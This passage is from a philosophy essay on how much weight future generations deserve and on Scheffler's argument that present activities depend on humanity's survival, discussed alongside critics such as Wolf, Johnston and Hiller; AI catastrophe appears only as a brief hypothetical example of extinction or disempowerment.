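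Still, Lloyd's view, unlike one based on kinship, can give people in the far future less weight than living strangers, because strangers alive today are close to us in time. He compares donating $3,500 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which saves about one life, with spending the same sum on preventing extinction by biotechnology. On the most optimistic estimate he considers, the second donation adds 500 lives in expectation, nearly all of them in the distant future. Lloyd assumes for the sake of argument that adding a life is as important as saving one. Even then, the malaria donation is better if remote lives have clearly less than 1/500 of the weight of a living stranger's life, which he finds plausible.

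Kinship could not support that conclusion for an individual donor, because most children at risk of malaria are as much strangers to her as people in the far future are. The result also depends on the figures used. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that money spent on reducing the risk from AI saves 4,000 times as many lives as the same money spent on bednets, so bednets would be the better choice only if a remote life had less than 1/4,000 of the weight of a present one.

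Riedener agrees that a successful reply to longtermism has to explain why we may care less about the far future than about living strangers. He suggests that we know too little about how people will live in a million years to genuinely appreciate what will be good in their lives, and that acting as if we did would be inauthentic. This seems a better explanation of why remote people move us less than of why they should count for less, but it fits the couple who have no wishes about the year 3000.

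### Stopping after a few generations

A hard cut-off avoids assigning small weights to an endless series of generations. If nobody after the third generation counts, it doesn't matter whether humanity lasts for another thousand years or another billion. The rule also resembles how many people talk about the future, since they tend to stop at their grandchildren or great-grandchildren.

It is hard to decide where the cut-off should fall. People are born every day, so a population doesn't divide into generations as a family does. A limit of 90 years would give full weight to someone born just before it and none to someone born a week later, though the same disaster might kill them both. A cut-off is also much harsher than Parfit's suggestion that concern should level off, so that the sixth generation might count about as much as the fifth. The cut-off gives the fourth generation no weight,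 which is less than we owe to a living stranger.

One might defend the limit by saying that we can't predict what will happen in 90 years. Parfit replied to a similar argument that it confuses how likely an effect is with how far in the future it is. If a remote effect is less likely, we should give it less weight for that reason. But if we know that a cask of waste will leak in 200 years, the date gives us no further reason to ignore the leak.

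The limit also moves. A 90-year horizon ends in 2116 if we count from 2026, and in 2146 if we count from 2056. Suppose the cask will leak in 2226, and that we could fix it today for $1 million, while a repair in the next century would cost $100 million. The leak is outside our horizon, so we spend nothing. It comes inside the horizon in 2136, and from then on everybody wishes that we had acted. The rule gives us no reason to fix the cask now, even though we can predict that later generations will wish we had.

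The economists Phelps and Pollak studied a milder form of this problem in their 1968 paper *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, which examines how much a society saves when each generation cares about later ones, but less than about itself. Suppose we count our own well-being at 1 and that of each of the next two generations at 0.5. We save some money and would like those two generations to share it equally. When the next generation takes over, it counts itself at 1 and its successor at 0.5, so it keeps more than half. No generation can decide for the others, so each has to choose how much to save knowing that its successors will follow their own preferences.

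Weights that fall by a constant percentage avoid such reversals. If the generation of 2086 matters more than that of 2116 by a certain proportion today, it will matter more by the same proportion in 2056. But at a constant rate, the weight of remote people eventually falls below any floor. At 1.5% a year, saving one person today is more important than saving a billion people about 1,400 years from now. Lloyd finds such results extremely implausible, so he accepts inconsistent plans in order to keep a floor.

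This inconsistency between generations may not be a serious problem. Mogensen argues that a single person's outlook should be consistent, but successive generations are different people with different loyalties. Lloyd thinks the problem can arise even within a single good life. He imagines a man who sets up a charitable foundation while married to an archaeologist, and learns that he will later be widowed and marry a cancer researcher. The man now has a reason to commit the money permanently to his first wife's museum, but later he will have a reason to want it for his second wife's research.

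These replies work well for gradual changes of loyalty but are less reassuring about the cask. Even if nobody's loyalties change, the people of 2136 could inherit a bill a hundred times larger than ours, so a plan can be wasteful without being contradictory.

A limit on sacrifice is more promising than a limit on concern. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, without pure time preference, a generation might have to save at least two-thirds of its income for later generations, which he thought an unacceptable strain. Parfit suggested that people who share this reaction believe that no generation has to give up more than a certain amount, not that later benefits matter less and less. Such a limit fits common-sense morality, and it implies that we should pay for a cheap repair to the cask whether the leak is due in 80 years or in 200.

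### Applying the weights to extinction

Like Barro's formula, these weights describe how much later people count if they exist. They therefore don't show that extinction is worse than the deaths it causes, and they are relevant to extinction only for someone who also cares whether humanity continues.

People can be concerned about future generations to different degrees. Beard and Kaczmarek describe a case from the economist Partha Dasgupta in which we can either save a person, who will then have 50 more happy years, or let that person die and create someone new who will have 50 equally happy years. Many people think we have a stronger reason to save the existing person. They can think this and still believe that creating the new person has some value.

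Someone might value a new life a tenth as much as a similar life saved. At a discount rate of 1.5% a year, the loss of all later generations would then count about 0.18 times as much as the loss of the present generation, instead of 1.8 times. With a three-generation cut-off, it would count 0.3 times as much. If new lives count for nothing, both figures are zero, whatever the value of δ.

Beard and Kaczmarek defend pure time preference and still think it does little to weaken the case against extinction. They are right that it makes humanity's survival more important relative to small improvements in the very distant future. But they also call the overall reduction "relatively small and unimportant", and the table suggests otherwise, since raising the rate from 0.1% to 1.5% a year cuts the total from 33 to 1.8.

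One of their own arguments for favouring the present may be weaker for extinction than for most other problems. They imagine two mineshafts joined by a one-way tunnel from shaft A to shaft B. Miners trapped in B can get help from either shaft, while those trapped in A can get help only from others in A. Someone in A should therefore be more concerned about those trapped in A. Similarly, only we can help present people, while future people can also help one another. That is a fair reason to leave some of the next century's problems to the people living then, but if AI kills everyone in 2040, there will be no later generations to put it right.

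Permanent disempowerment is different because people go on living, so conditional concern is enough. If the loss of control made every later life half as good, the loss to later generations would be 0.9 times the total value of the present generation's lives at a discount rate of 1.5% a year. With a cut-off after three generations, it would be 1.5 times that value if the harm began at once. If machines took control so gradually that life got worse only from the fourth generation on, the loss to later generations counted under the cut-off would be zero.

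## Whether present activities would lose their value if humanity were about to end

How much weight later generations should get doesn't settle whether people alive now have any reason to want successors. They may have one because some of what they already do depends on later people, as a medical researcher's work depends on future patients. If many ordinary activities depend on later people in a similar way, even someone who feels nothing for strangers centuries away has a stake in humanity's continuation.

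Scheffler made this argument in *The Afterlife* (2012), lectures he gave at Berkeley and published a year later in *Death and the Afterlife* with comments by other philosophers. By "the afterlife" he means the collective afterlife, the survival of other people after one's own death. He does not believe that anyone survives their own death.

### The doomsday scenario

Scheffler asks how you would live if you knew that you would reach a normal age but that a giant asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He admits that he can only guess, on behalf of himself and anyone who shares his attitudes, chiefly people who expect no life after death.

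He thinks few people would say that an event after their death can't matter to them. If so, people care about more than their own experiences. He also doubts that many would try to calculate whether the end of all love and joy outweighs the end of all cruelty and pain, which suggests to him that we don't simply want whatever has the best consequences. Most people would feel what he calls, with deliberate understatement, "profound dismay", because valuing something normally involves wanting it to last, and everything they value is about to disappear at once.

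Part of the dismay would be for family and friends, who would all die suddenly and mostly too young. Scheffler sets this part aside because it is strong enough to obscure the other reasons for dismay. He also describes a variation, taken from a novel by P. D. James, in which humanity becomes infertile and dies out without anyone dying early.

Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, suggests that the dismay may instead be distress on behalf of the last people alive, who would see their plans fail, grieve for one another and think constantly about death. That would be conditional concern, which gives us a reason to spare the last generation its suffering but no reason to want another generation after it. So dismay alone doesn't show that people want humanity to continue, and Scheffler's case depends more on what people would stop doing.

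Scheffler's central claim, the afterlife conjecture, is that people in the infertile world "would lose confidence in the value of many sorts of activities", would stop seeing any reason for many of their usual pursuits, and would lose their emotional attachment to much of what they do. The conjecture covers many activities but not all, and he doesn't think he needs an exact list. He doesn't try to prove it, but he finds it plausible, hopes his audience will too, and stipulates that it is true to see what follows. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, recommends that philosophers turn to social science here, since how much people value future generations is an empirical question.

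### Long-term goals, traditions and pleasures

Scheffler's leading example is the search for a cure for cancer. A cure may be a long way off, so researchers may not find one before humanity ends. The point of a cure is also to help many people over a long period, which doomsday would prevent. Much other research has at least one of these features, as do political campaigns and efforts to protect buildings against earthquakes. *The Importance of the Afterlife. Seriously*, a short newspaper version of Scheffler's argument, adds the example of a carpenter who cares about building things to last.

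Scheffler accepts that this is common sense about means and ends, because nobody pursues a goal they know they can't reach, but he thinks the example also shows something more surprising. Researchers happily work towards cures that they expect to arrive after their own deaths, yet the work would seem pointless to them if everyone else were about to die.

Even so, the example is weaker than he makes it. He writes that an immediate cure would bring benefits only for "a very short period of time", but the asteroid strikes thirty days after your death, which may be a long way off. A researcher of 30 who will live to 80 has fifty years. If a cure took twenty years to find and then helped a million people a year, it would help thirty million before the asteroid struck. That is fewer people than she had hoped to help, but her work would still be worth doing. A researcher of 79 with the same lifespan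 might well decide to stop.

Traditions depend on successors more directly, since they mainly exist to preserve what people value beyond a single lifetime. Someone who teaches a dying language is trying to pass it on, and would be certain to fail if humanity were about to end. Altshuler (2020), in *The Significance of Future Generations*, extends the point to hobbies. A home brewer may start for the taste and the fun of experimenting, but people who stick with a hobby tend to join groups, teach younger members and want the craft to outlive them. Those who are more committed would therefore lose more if there were no future generations.

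Belonging to something that lasts can also make one's own death easier to face. Altshuler describes a 1961 editorial in which the political thinker Hans Morgenthau argued that, as religious belief declines, people look for immortality in the world they leave behind. A nuclear war would destroy their works along with everyone who might remember them.

Novels, paintings and scholarship have no practical goal, but their makers usually have an audience in mind, and in the doomsday scenario that audience will soon be gone. Having children would also lose much of its appeal if the children were certain to die within a month of their parents.

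Reading, music, good food and sex seem most likely to keep their value, because they reward us at the time. In James's novel people lose interest even in these, and the government opens porn shops to revive sexual desire. Scheffler doesn't insist that this would happen. He suggests more cautiously that we think of such pleasures as parts of a good life, and that our idea of a good life may assume a place in a long chain of generations. Without that chain, he says, we can't take it for granted that reading *The Catcher in the Rye* or eating an excellent meal would be as rewarding. Perhaps we can't, but this uncertainty isn't evidence that they would be less rewarding.

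He also lists exceptions. Relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever. Friendship would keep much of its importance and might gain some as people comforted one another, but friends also need shared interests, and some of those might fade. What happens in a game of Monopoly never mattered outside it, so humanity's end can't make the game pointless, though he is unsure whether people would still feel like playing.

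Whether an activity would lose its value also depends on how humanity ends. Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, points out that protecting the African rhino from human beings would be futile if an asteroid were about to destroy the planet. If humans alone were dying out, the project could become more urgent.

### Losing interest and being right to

People can lose interest in something that is still worth doing. A man with depression may stop caring about his garden, but this doesn't show that gardening is worthless. So even if the afterlife conjecture is true, we can still ask whether people would be right to lose interest and whether their activities would be worth less.

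Scheffler distinguishes three claims. The first is about our attitudes: many things matter to us only while we are confident that others will outlive us. The second is that we have good reason to care about those things only if others really will outlive us. The third is that the things themselves are valuable only if others will outlive us. The conjecture directly supports only the first claim.

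Scheffler imagines that your activities have stopped mattering to you because you believe humanity is about to end. An all-powerful being can either restore humanity's future or give you a drug that makes you falsely believe it has one. Either would bring back your enthusiasm. Scheffler expects that we wouldn't regard the two offers as equally good, because after taking the drug we would be mistaken to value what we were doing. He concludes that we tacitly assume that the value of our activities depends on whether humanity actually has a future.

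This preference has another explanation. Anyone who wants humanity to survive will refuse to exchange its survival for a pill, whatever they think about the value of their work. Scheffler also acknowledges that our beliefs could be false even if he has described them correctly. He finds it implausible that people would be mistaken to give up cancer research, or work meant to keep a community alive. He is less certain about other activities. A historian in the infertile world, for example, might lose faith in his planned research on Bulgarian military history. We could say that the historian is wrong and the research is as valuable as before, but Scheffler is tempted to say that he has learned how much its value depended on being part of a continuing human history.

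*Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* (2018) also separates the question of how people would react from that of how they ought to react, and challenges some conclusions Scheffler seems inclined to accept about the second question.

The distinction matters in practice if a catastrophe arrives without warning. Suppose AI unexpectedly kills everyone in 2040. If only our attitudes depend on the future, nobody loses any enthusiasm, since until the last day everyone expects humanity to continue. This part of Scheffler's argument would then add no loss beyond the deaths, which a present-person view already counts. But if the value of activities depends on what actually happens, a cancer researcher who died content in 2035 will have spent her career on work that achieved nothing. A present-person view could count that as a loss to her if it accepts that events after people's deaths can make their lives go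 worse.

### Wolf and Frankfurt on what would remain

The philosopher Susan Wolf, in her comment on the lectures, focuses on how we ought to react to the news that humanity is about to end. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks the news would disorient and unsettle us at first, but we would have no good reason not to "snap out of it" eventually. We could still "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other", and our relationships might even become more important.

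Helping each other is the strongest item on her list. A patient in pain needs morphine whether or not there will be patients in a hundred years. Cooking, cleaning, nursing and driving mainly benefit people who are alive when the work is done, so this work would keep most of its point even if an asteroid were due in fifty years. In an infertile world, the last people would need a great deal of care, and somebody would have to prepare for it.

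Scheffler doubts that people who had always known they were the last generation would take it calmly, as they might if people despaired at the news only because it upset their expectations. He thinks it at least as plausible that they would lack confidence in their activities from the outset.

One of Scheffler's own observations supports Wolf, however. He notes that most people who don't expect a personal afterlife carry on quite well, with projects and friendships that matter greatly to them. Yet many people have sincerely believed that life would be pointless without one. If people can so badly misjudge how they would cope without a personal afterlife, they may also be misjudging how they would cope without a collective one.

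Harry Frankfurt, another of the commentators, points to final value, the value something has for its own sake and not for what it brings about. In the passage that Altshuler quotes, Frankfurt says that doomsday would not affect "whatever we value for its own sake", which includes much more than comfort and pleasure. An artist may find it enormously satisfying to paint a marvellous picture even if nobody will be alive to admire it more than thirty days after her death.

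Altshuler replies that someone can regard philosophy as valuable for its own sake and still see no point in producing more of it. He imagines Frankfurt alone on an island that will sink into the sea soon after his death, before anyone finds it. Altshuler suspects that most of us, in Frankfurt's place, would not go on writing replies to Scheffler. Thinking a problem through may be interesting in itself, but writing is hard work, and people do it partly for readers who can recognise that it is good.

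But the island has no readers, while the painter in the doomsday scenario has an audience for the rest of her life. Altshuler answers that the approval has to continue after the artist's time, because otherwise good work might look no different from work that suits a passing fashion. That may be true of someone who hopes to write a classic, but it is much less convincing for a pianist who plays for friends on Sunday evenings.

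Frankfurt also questioned how much we can learn about ourselves from our wish for humanity to continue. He suggested that we may learn little more than that natural selection has given us this wish. Scheffler says in the lectures that an evolutionary explanation of parental love would not show that parents don't really love their children. He is right that a wish with an evolutionary origin can be genuine, but we may still have no good reason to act on it.

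Scheffler and his critics partly agree. As Altshuler reports, Scheffler grants that plenty of our projects might keep their value, and the dispute is often about how many would and how much value they would keep. His argument is strong for work whose results arrive after the worker's death, but Wolf and Frankfurt have the better case about activities that are complete in themselves.

### Johnston's Ponzi scheme

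The philosopher Mark Johnston, who reviewed the book for Boston Review, thinks Scheffler's argument ends up contradicting the obvious fact that some lives have been worthwhile. Johnston starts from the claim that things can matter now only if humanity has a future, and asks what kind of future that would have to be. He finds a future of Mafia-like families fighting across the galaxy, or of human beings living as docile food for aliens, as demoralising as no future at all, and in some moods more so. If the future gives our activities their point, it seems that the people living in it must have valuable lives themselves.

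But suppose a generation's lives can be valuable only if some later generation's lives are. The last generation has no successors, so its lives have no value, and therefore neither do those of any earlier generation. The same regress arose when the chance to raise children was a condition of an adequate life. On this view, human lives could have value only if the generations never ended. Human value would work like a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with the money of later ones and collapses when no more can be found.

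The same objection may apply to the French philosopher Simone de Beauvoir's account of action, which Altshuler compares with Scheffler's. She held that a project keeps its meaning only if other free people can take it up, as an engineer hopes that others will use her bridge. The last people alive would have nobody to take up their projects.

Johnston concludes that value can't depend on the future in this way. He points to what he calls simple human joy, which comes from eating, dancing, conversation, raising children and listening to stories, and doesn't need anything later to confirm it. He also thinks it is valuable to help people in distress now. Even the last generation, he thinks, might feel a thankful joy for all the good there had been in human lives.

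This defeats Scheffler's boldest claims, such as that "the very idea that things matter" stays secure only if humanity has a future, but not the more modest claim that many activities depend on later people to some extent. Suppose a chemist in the second-to-last generation develops a painkiller for the last one. Scheffler accepts that relief from severe pain would matter even at the end, so the chemist's work has a point and the regress stops at its first step.

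Johnston's example of the aliens' food is also relevant to permanent disempowerment. If the survivors could do nothing worthwhile under machine control, a political reformer's work today would lose almost as much value as it would if humanity died out. A cancer researcher's work would lose less, because a cure could still help the survivors.

### Why an end in billions of years does not trouble us

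Humanity will die out some day even if we avoid every present danger. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, the nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. His doctor assures him this won't happen for billions of years. Scheffler says Alvy might have a point if the end were due soon after his death. It is not obvious why an end in eighty years should cast doubt on the value of the homework if an end in billions of years does not.

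Scheffler accepts that humanity's end in the distant future doesn't trouble most people. He says we need humanity to survive only for a "healthy and indefinitely long period" after our deaths to keep our composure. He isn't sure that we have a reason for this, and speculates that we simply don't know how to fit billions of years into our thinking about what matters.

Our inability to grasp the end of the universe explains our calm but doesn't justify it. If that is the only reason we are calm, a better imagination might leave us as gloomy as Alvy. Wolf instead concludes that Alvy has ample time and good reason to do his homework now, and would still have both if humanity were going to end within a century.

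The philosopher James Lenman, whose *On Becoming Extinct* (2002) Scheffler cites, argued that since humans will die out anyway, it makes no difference from an impersonal point of view whether they do so sooner or later. He thought that each generation nevertheless has reasons of its own to prefer later. (Longtermists would reject the first part.)

Scheffler's own examples suggest a better answer to Alvy. An activity needs enough time for its results to arrive and do most of their good. Homework may need a decade or two, a cure for cancer perhaps a century, and a religious tradition much longer. Hardly anyone composes a symphony for listeners a billion years from now. An end in thirty years would therefore cut off much of what people are working for, while an end in billions of years would cut off almost nothing. Altshuler similarly argues that individuals choose their projects with a rough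 sense of how much time they have, so the news that they will die soon upsets plans they made knowing they would die eventually.

Hiller takes "indefinitely" to mean that humanity's future has no set limit that we know of and that we have good reason to expect it to be very long. The length of the future seems to matter more than whether its end is unknown. If astronomers proved that a comet would destroy the Earth in exactly 5,000 years, few researchers would close their laboratories. But if humanity had a 50% chance of dying out in each decade, many long-term projects would look doubtful, even though nobody would know the date of the end.

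Likewise, if a researcher accepts the 5% risk of an AI catastrophe from the 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the expected benefits of her work fall by at most about 5%. That is a reason to want the risk reduced, but not to give up her research.

How long a future people need also depends on how much of the value of their activities is self-standing. For illustration, let a share s of that value be independent of the future, and let the rest depend on how valuable the next generation's activities are. With V(t) for the value of generation t's activities, as a fraction of the most they could have,

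V(t) = s + (1 − s)V(t+1)

The last generation has only s. A generation with m successors has 1 − (1 − s)^(m+1).

| Generations still to come | Half is self-standing | A tenth is self-standing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 75% | 19% |
| 3 | 94% | 34% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 65% |
| 43 | almost 100% | 99% |

If none of the value of present activities is self-standing, every figure is zero, as in Johnston's Ponzi scheme. If half of it is, three more generations are enough to secure nearly all the value. Even if only a tenth is, 43 generations, or about 1,300 years, are enough. These figures already account for our successors' own need for successors.

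In the newspaper version of his argument, Scheffler asks only that humanity survive "at least for a good long time". Johnston observes in Boston Review that a person's own need for successors might extend only a few generations. If only that need mattered, we could accept horrible global warming after those generations, or a slow AI catastrophe that began in the year 4000. Learning that humanity would last another 10,000 years instead of a million might make a cancer researcher sad, but it would give her almost no reason to change her plans.

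## Whether unborn strangers matter more to us than our own survival

A cancer researcher may need only a few generations of successors but still need them badly. Scheffler thinks most of us have a similarly strong need for future people, and that the existence of people we will never know matters more to us, in certain respects, than our own survival or that of the people we love.

Scheffler's claim that unborn strangers matter more to us than our own survival is hard to believe. *After the Meteor Strike*, a review in the London Review of Books, doubts that concern for humankind as a whole could outweigh self-love and tribalism. If Scheffler is right, though, ordinary concern is much closer to a longtermist view than Broad's circles suggest.

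### A world without births

The asteroid scenario cannot show that unborn strangers matter more to us than our own survival, because the early deaths of family and friends would horrify even someone who cared nothing for later generations.

Scheffler therefore relies on the infertile world of P. D. James's 1992 novel *The Children of Men*. The story takes place in 2021, more than 25 years after the last recorded birth, and humanity will die out as the youngest adults grow old. Much of the world has collapsed into anarchy, and suicide has increased.

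Scheffler needs only the story's premise, in which nobody has to die sooner than they otherwise would. Your daughter and your friends still live to 85. If the prospect would still appal you, he argues, your dismay can't be about people you love dying early, and part of it must be about the end of humanity itself.

The premise removes the strongest particular loyalty, the one to living individuals, but leaves others in place. Scheffler acknowledges that nations and traditions would die out sooner than expected, so a Welsh speaker might grieve for Welsh more than for humanity.

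An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would be more like the asteroid, so we can infer little from people's horror at the idea about how much they want successors.

### Everyone now alive will die anyway

Scheffler compares the infertile world with the fact that everyone alive today will be dead in little more than a century. He observes that there are "no crisis meetings of world leaders" about this. Many people are terrified of their own deaths, but they go on working, marrying and making plans. In the infertile world, people die at the same ages as they otherwise would, and the essential difference is that nobody comes after them. Scheffler concludes that the absence of future people would trouble us more, in some ways, than the deaths of everyone who exists.

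Scheffler considers the suggestion that the infertile world is worse simply because society ends, and replies that this only redescribes the difference, since society would end because no new people were born. He also explains why his conclusion surprises us. We expect our own deaths, so we know how we feel about them, but we take humanity's survival for granted and so never find out how we would feel without it.

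He uses "matters more" mainly to mean that our ability to find our lives worthwhile depends more on humanity's survival than on our own. He doesn't say that we are generally more willing to act for humanity than for ourselves. Even so, he thinks this dependence reveals a limit to our egoism.

But depending on people is different from caring about them. A baker may depend on her customers more than on her sister without loving them more. Scheffler considers a similar problem. If a mineral deficiency made us lose confidence in everything we do, we wouldn't say the mineral mattered more to us than our lives. He thinks humanity's survival is different because it also matters to us in its own right, and because we would see its loss as a reason for other things to matter less. But the baker may also be fond of her customers, and losing them would give her a good reason to stop getting up at four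 in the morning, even if her sister matters far more to her.

Scheffler also offers a direct choice between dying sooner and having humanity survive you, or living longer as the only human being on Earth. He would unhesitatingly choose to die sooner, but largely because he thinks a life alone would be almost worthless. Niko Kolodny, who edited *Death and the Afterlife*, suggested a variant without the loneliness, in which you can die sooner and have humanity survive, or live to old age and have humanity perish when you do.

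Many people would surely give up some years in Kolodny's case. But everyone alive at your death would die with you, so a present-person view also recommends dying sooner. A better test would be to suppose that everyone had become infertile, and that you could give up ten years of your life so that births could resume. Someone who agreed would show real concern for humanity's continuation, or at least a strong sense of duty. It still wouldn't follow that unborn strangers mattered more to them than their own survival, because ten years is not a whole life. They also wouldn't have to lose anyone they love.

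### Other reasons to dread an infertile world

People in James's world have more to fear than the lack of successors. The youngest will grow old with nobody to nurse them, produce their food or keep the electricity running, and the last few will be lonely. Hiller points out that people in the novel hoard goods for their old age, which contributes to the breakdown of society. In Alfonso Cuarón's 2006 film version, the factions keep fighting after a child is born at the end, so the lack of births may not be the main reason for the breakdown. A present-person view already counts all this misery in full.

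Scheffler accepts that the problem of old age is serious and could spread to older generations. Young people who expected nobody to look after them might become less willing to look after their parents, who might then do less for their own parents. He responds by imagining that robots keep the last generation comfortable. He finds it incredible that people would then face the end of humanity as calmly as they now face their own deaths.

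He may be right that some dismay would remain. But we can also suppose that the last people live together in a pleasant town and that none of them ends up alone. Many of us would still be sorry that human history stopped there, though it is much less clear that we would sink into apathy and despair. James described a world with hoarding, neglect and political collapse, and the more of these we take away, the less we can infer from her description about how people would react.

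### Two losses at once

Hiller has a more basic objection, which applies even if the infertile world would be a catastrophe. In that world, everyone now alive dies and no one replaces them. In the ordinary world, everyone now alive also dies, but new people replace them. Comparing the two worlds can show how bad it is to lose later generations when we are going to die anyway, but not whether that loss alone would be worse than our deaths alone.

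He imagines someone crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. If she loses the apples, she can live on the oranges. If she then loses the oranges, she will die. Losing the oranges is the disaster, but the oranges are no more valuable than the apples, which would have kept her alive if she had lost the oranges first.

Hiller uses invented numbers to show how the same mistake could arise with generations. "Very long lives" here means that people now alive survive as long as we expect humanity to last.

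| | Later generations | No later generations |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive have very long lives | 11,000 | ? |
| People now alive have normal lives | 10,000 | 100 |

When there are later generations, replacing very long lives with normal ones reduces the total value by 1,000. Losing the later generations as well reduces it by another 9,900. These figures imply that later generations matter almost ten times as much to us as our own survival only if the two values simply add up, in which case very long lives without later generations would have a value of 1,100. Scheffler's comparison doesn't establish that value. It could be 10,500 without changing the other three figures, and we would then prefer very long lives without later generations to normal lives with them.

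Hiller imagines that humanity has long known it will die out with the present generation, and that a benevolent deity then offers either later generations or very long lives for the people already here. He conjectures that many people, if not most, would choose the very long lives. Some might refuse them because they expect to get bored, but he thinks this would not show that they value strangers more than themselves.

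Someone might object that apples and oranges are only means to staying alive, while people matter in themselves and can't replace one another. Hiller replies that future people are replaceable but present people are not. We don't regard it as a tragedy if a change of plan leads to a different but equally happy population in 2150, but a widow would not be consoled by the offer of an equally good husband.

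Hiller's objection to the ranking seems to me decisive, but his further conclusion doesn't follow. He suggests that if we care much less about future generations at the deepest level, we shouldn't be very motivated to help them. But the traveller who has already lost her apples still has every reason to guard her oranges. We are in a similar position, because none of us can live for a million years. What we would choose if we could live that long has little bearing on how much we should do now to prevent extinction.

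### Lives planned around death

Altshuler accepts that many of our activities depend on people living after us but denies that this reveals a limit to our egoism. We chose our projects knowing that we would die, so naturally the prospect of death doesn't ruin them. A scientist who works on part of a problem and expects her students to continue has a plan that allows for her own death but not for a world without students.

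Altshuler argues that a fair comparison would involve people who began life as immortals and discovered as adults that they would die. They might have been traveling the universe to find out whether it is infinite, or recording the death of every star. The news would ruin most of their projects, just as infertility would ruin many of ours.

Scheffler agrees that discovering we were the last generation would be a terrible shock, but he doubts that people who had always known they were the last would be any calmer. Perhaps they wouldn't be, though they might choose projects that suited their situation, as we have done with ours. We have never met any such people, so his doubt is too weak to support the claim that unborn strangers matter more to us than our own survival.

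Altshuler also thinks we want humanity to continue partly because it lets something of us survive. People leave behind children, tombstones and works of art that express who they were. He draws on Parfit, who came to see survival as a matter of degree and found his own death less bad as a result, since others would remember him and act on his advice. Scheffler himself says having friends who outlive us makes the future "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers.

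This probably explains some of the dismay, but it doesn't explain all of it. Most people's traces fade quickly, and few of us could name our great-great-grandparents. A woman who expects to be forgotten by 2150 could still be appalled to learn that humanity would end that year. Altshuler allows that people may have other reasons for wanting humanity to continue. Hiller adds that even the wish for a legacy is not purely selfish, since it involves caring about the people who will keep the legacy alive.

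### Attachment without contribution

In *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race* (2016), Thaddeus Metz defends Scheffler's conclusion on different grounds. He takes Scheffler's main argument to be that the meaning of our lives depends on contributing to the well-being of later people. Many commentators have replied that doing good for ourselves or for people we already love would be enough. Metz argues instead that much of the meaning in our lives plausibly comes from our attachment to humanity's flourishing, not from anything we contribute to it.

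Attachment would also explain the reactions of people whom the argument about projects leaves out. A retired bus driver may have no unfinished work for infertility to spoil, but he could be just as appalled as the cancer researcher. Similarly, a father whose grown daughter no longer needs his help still has a great deal to lose if her life goes badly.

Even so, attachment can be weak or strong. The bus driver may be attached to both humanity and his football club but care far more about his daughter than about either. To show that he cares more about humanity than about her, we would need a case where he had to choose between the two. The infertility scenario doesn't involve that choice, because his daughter lives out her life whatever happens to humanity.

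### What remains without the ranking

If people would still find the infertile world worse than ours even if its last generation had a comfortable old age, they want there to be future people. Conditional concern, which covers later generations only if they are going to exist anyway, can't explain this, because infertility doesn't harm anyone who will exist later. People may want successors partly to continue their own work, but that is still a reason to want humanity to continue. This evidence comes only from imagined reactions, which James's picture of despair probably exaggerates, but it still counts against the idea that people's concern for later generations is only conditional.

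People's dismay at the news that no more children would be born doesn't show how much they care. Someone could be dismayed whether they value a new life as much as a similar life saved or only a hundredth as much.

The scenario also offers only two possibilities, an open future or no later generations. A couple who would be heartbroken if births stopped tomorrow might be satisfied with another three centuries, and might not give up much to turn three centuries into three thousand.

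## Attachment to humanity as a reason to want it to continue

A couple who would be satisfied with another three centuries of human history still want people to come after them. If they wanted this only because human lives are good and more would be better, three centuries should disappoint them, since three thousand years would contain ten times as many lives. They may instead be attached to humanity, as people are attached to a town or a language, and people usually want such things to last.

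Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, distinguishes two similar explanations of why extinction would be worse than the deaths it causes. Some philosophers point to the many flourishing lives the future could contain. Others think we should conserve humanity because it is a valuable thing that already exists.

### Scheffler's four reasons

Scheffler returned to the subject in *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018). The book is mainly about the reasons most of us already have for wanting later generations to exist and flourish, rather than what we owe them or which future would be best (Meijers and Wolters 2020, *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*). He thinks these reasons are largely not moral ones, and he sorts them into four kinds.

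Reasons of interest arise because present activities depend on later people, as Samuel Scheffler described in *Death and the Afterlife*. For example, a woman who is recording the memories of retired fishermen for a local archive has more reason to finish if somebody will one day listen to the recordings.

Reasons of love come from caring about humanity itself, an attachment similar to the one Metz described. A childless man of 90 with no unfinished projects may be glad to hear that the risk of nuclear war has fallen, even though he expects to die within the year. Scheffler thinks the end of humanity would sadden us for reasons beyond the damage to our projects, and that we wouldn't be sad to lose something we didn't care about.

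Reasons of valuation come from the other things we value, such as beautiful singing, close friendships, family celebrations and good jokes. These would disappear if humanity did, and nobody would be left to value anything. A choirmaster who loves choral music would be sorry to think that no one would ever sing it again, even if he had never given humanity as a whole much thought.

Reasons of reciprocity arise because people depend on one another. An architect who restores a cathedral relies on later congregations to make her work worthwhile, and they rely on her for a sound roof. Scheffler thinks we need later people for our peace of mind and for confidence that what we do has value, and that they need us to leave them a world they can live in.

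Scheffler (2021), in *Meaning and Value Across the Generations*, gives a practical reason for drawing attention to these motives. Humanity will survive only if enough people are strongly and steadily motivated to deal with the threats to it, and a sense of moral obligation may not be enough to sustain that motivation.

### Valuing something and wanting to preserve it

All four reasons rely on Scheffler's claim that valuing something includes a disposition to preserve it. He distinguishes valuing a thing from merely believing that it is valuable. You can believe that a rug in a shop is as fine as the one your family has owned for generations. But if you value the family rug, you will be upset when moths get into it, and you will think you have reasons to look after it that you don't have for the one in the shop.

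He calls this disposition conservative, in a non-political sense, and borrows part of the idea from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Cohen thought we should regret the destruction of a valuable thing even when something better replaces it. Suppose we could either add something worth 5 to the world without losing anything, or destroy something worth 5 and replace it with something worth 10. A utilitarian has no preference, because the total rises by 5 either way, but Cohen's conservative prefers the first option.

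Attachment also requires acquaintance, according to Scheffler. We can't value children we have not yet conceived in the way we value the children we have. But we can be attached to something that already exists and needs new people to last. A man who loves his choir, for example, has a reason to recruit singers he has never met. Similarly, even if we can't be attached to the people of 2326, our attachment to humanity can give us a reason to want them to exist.

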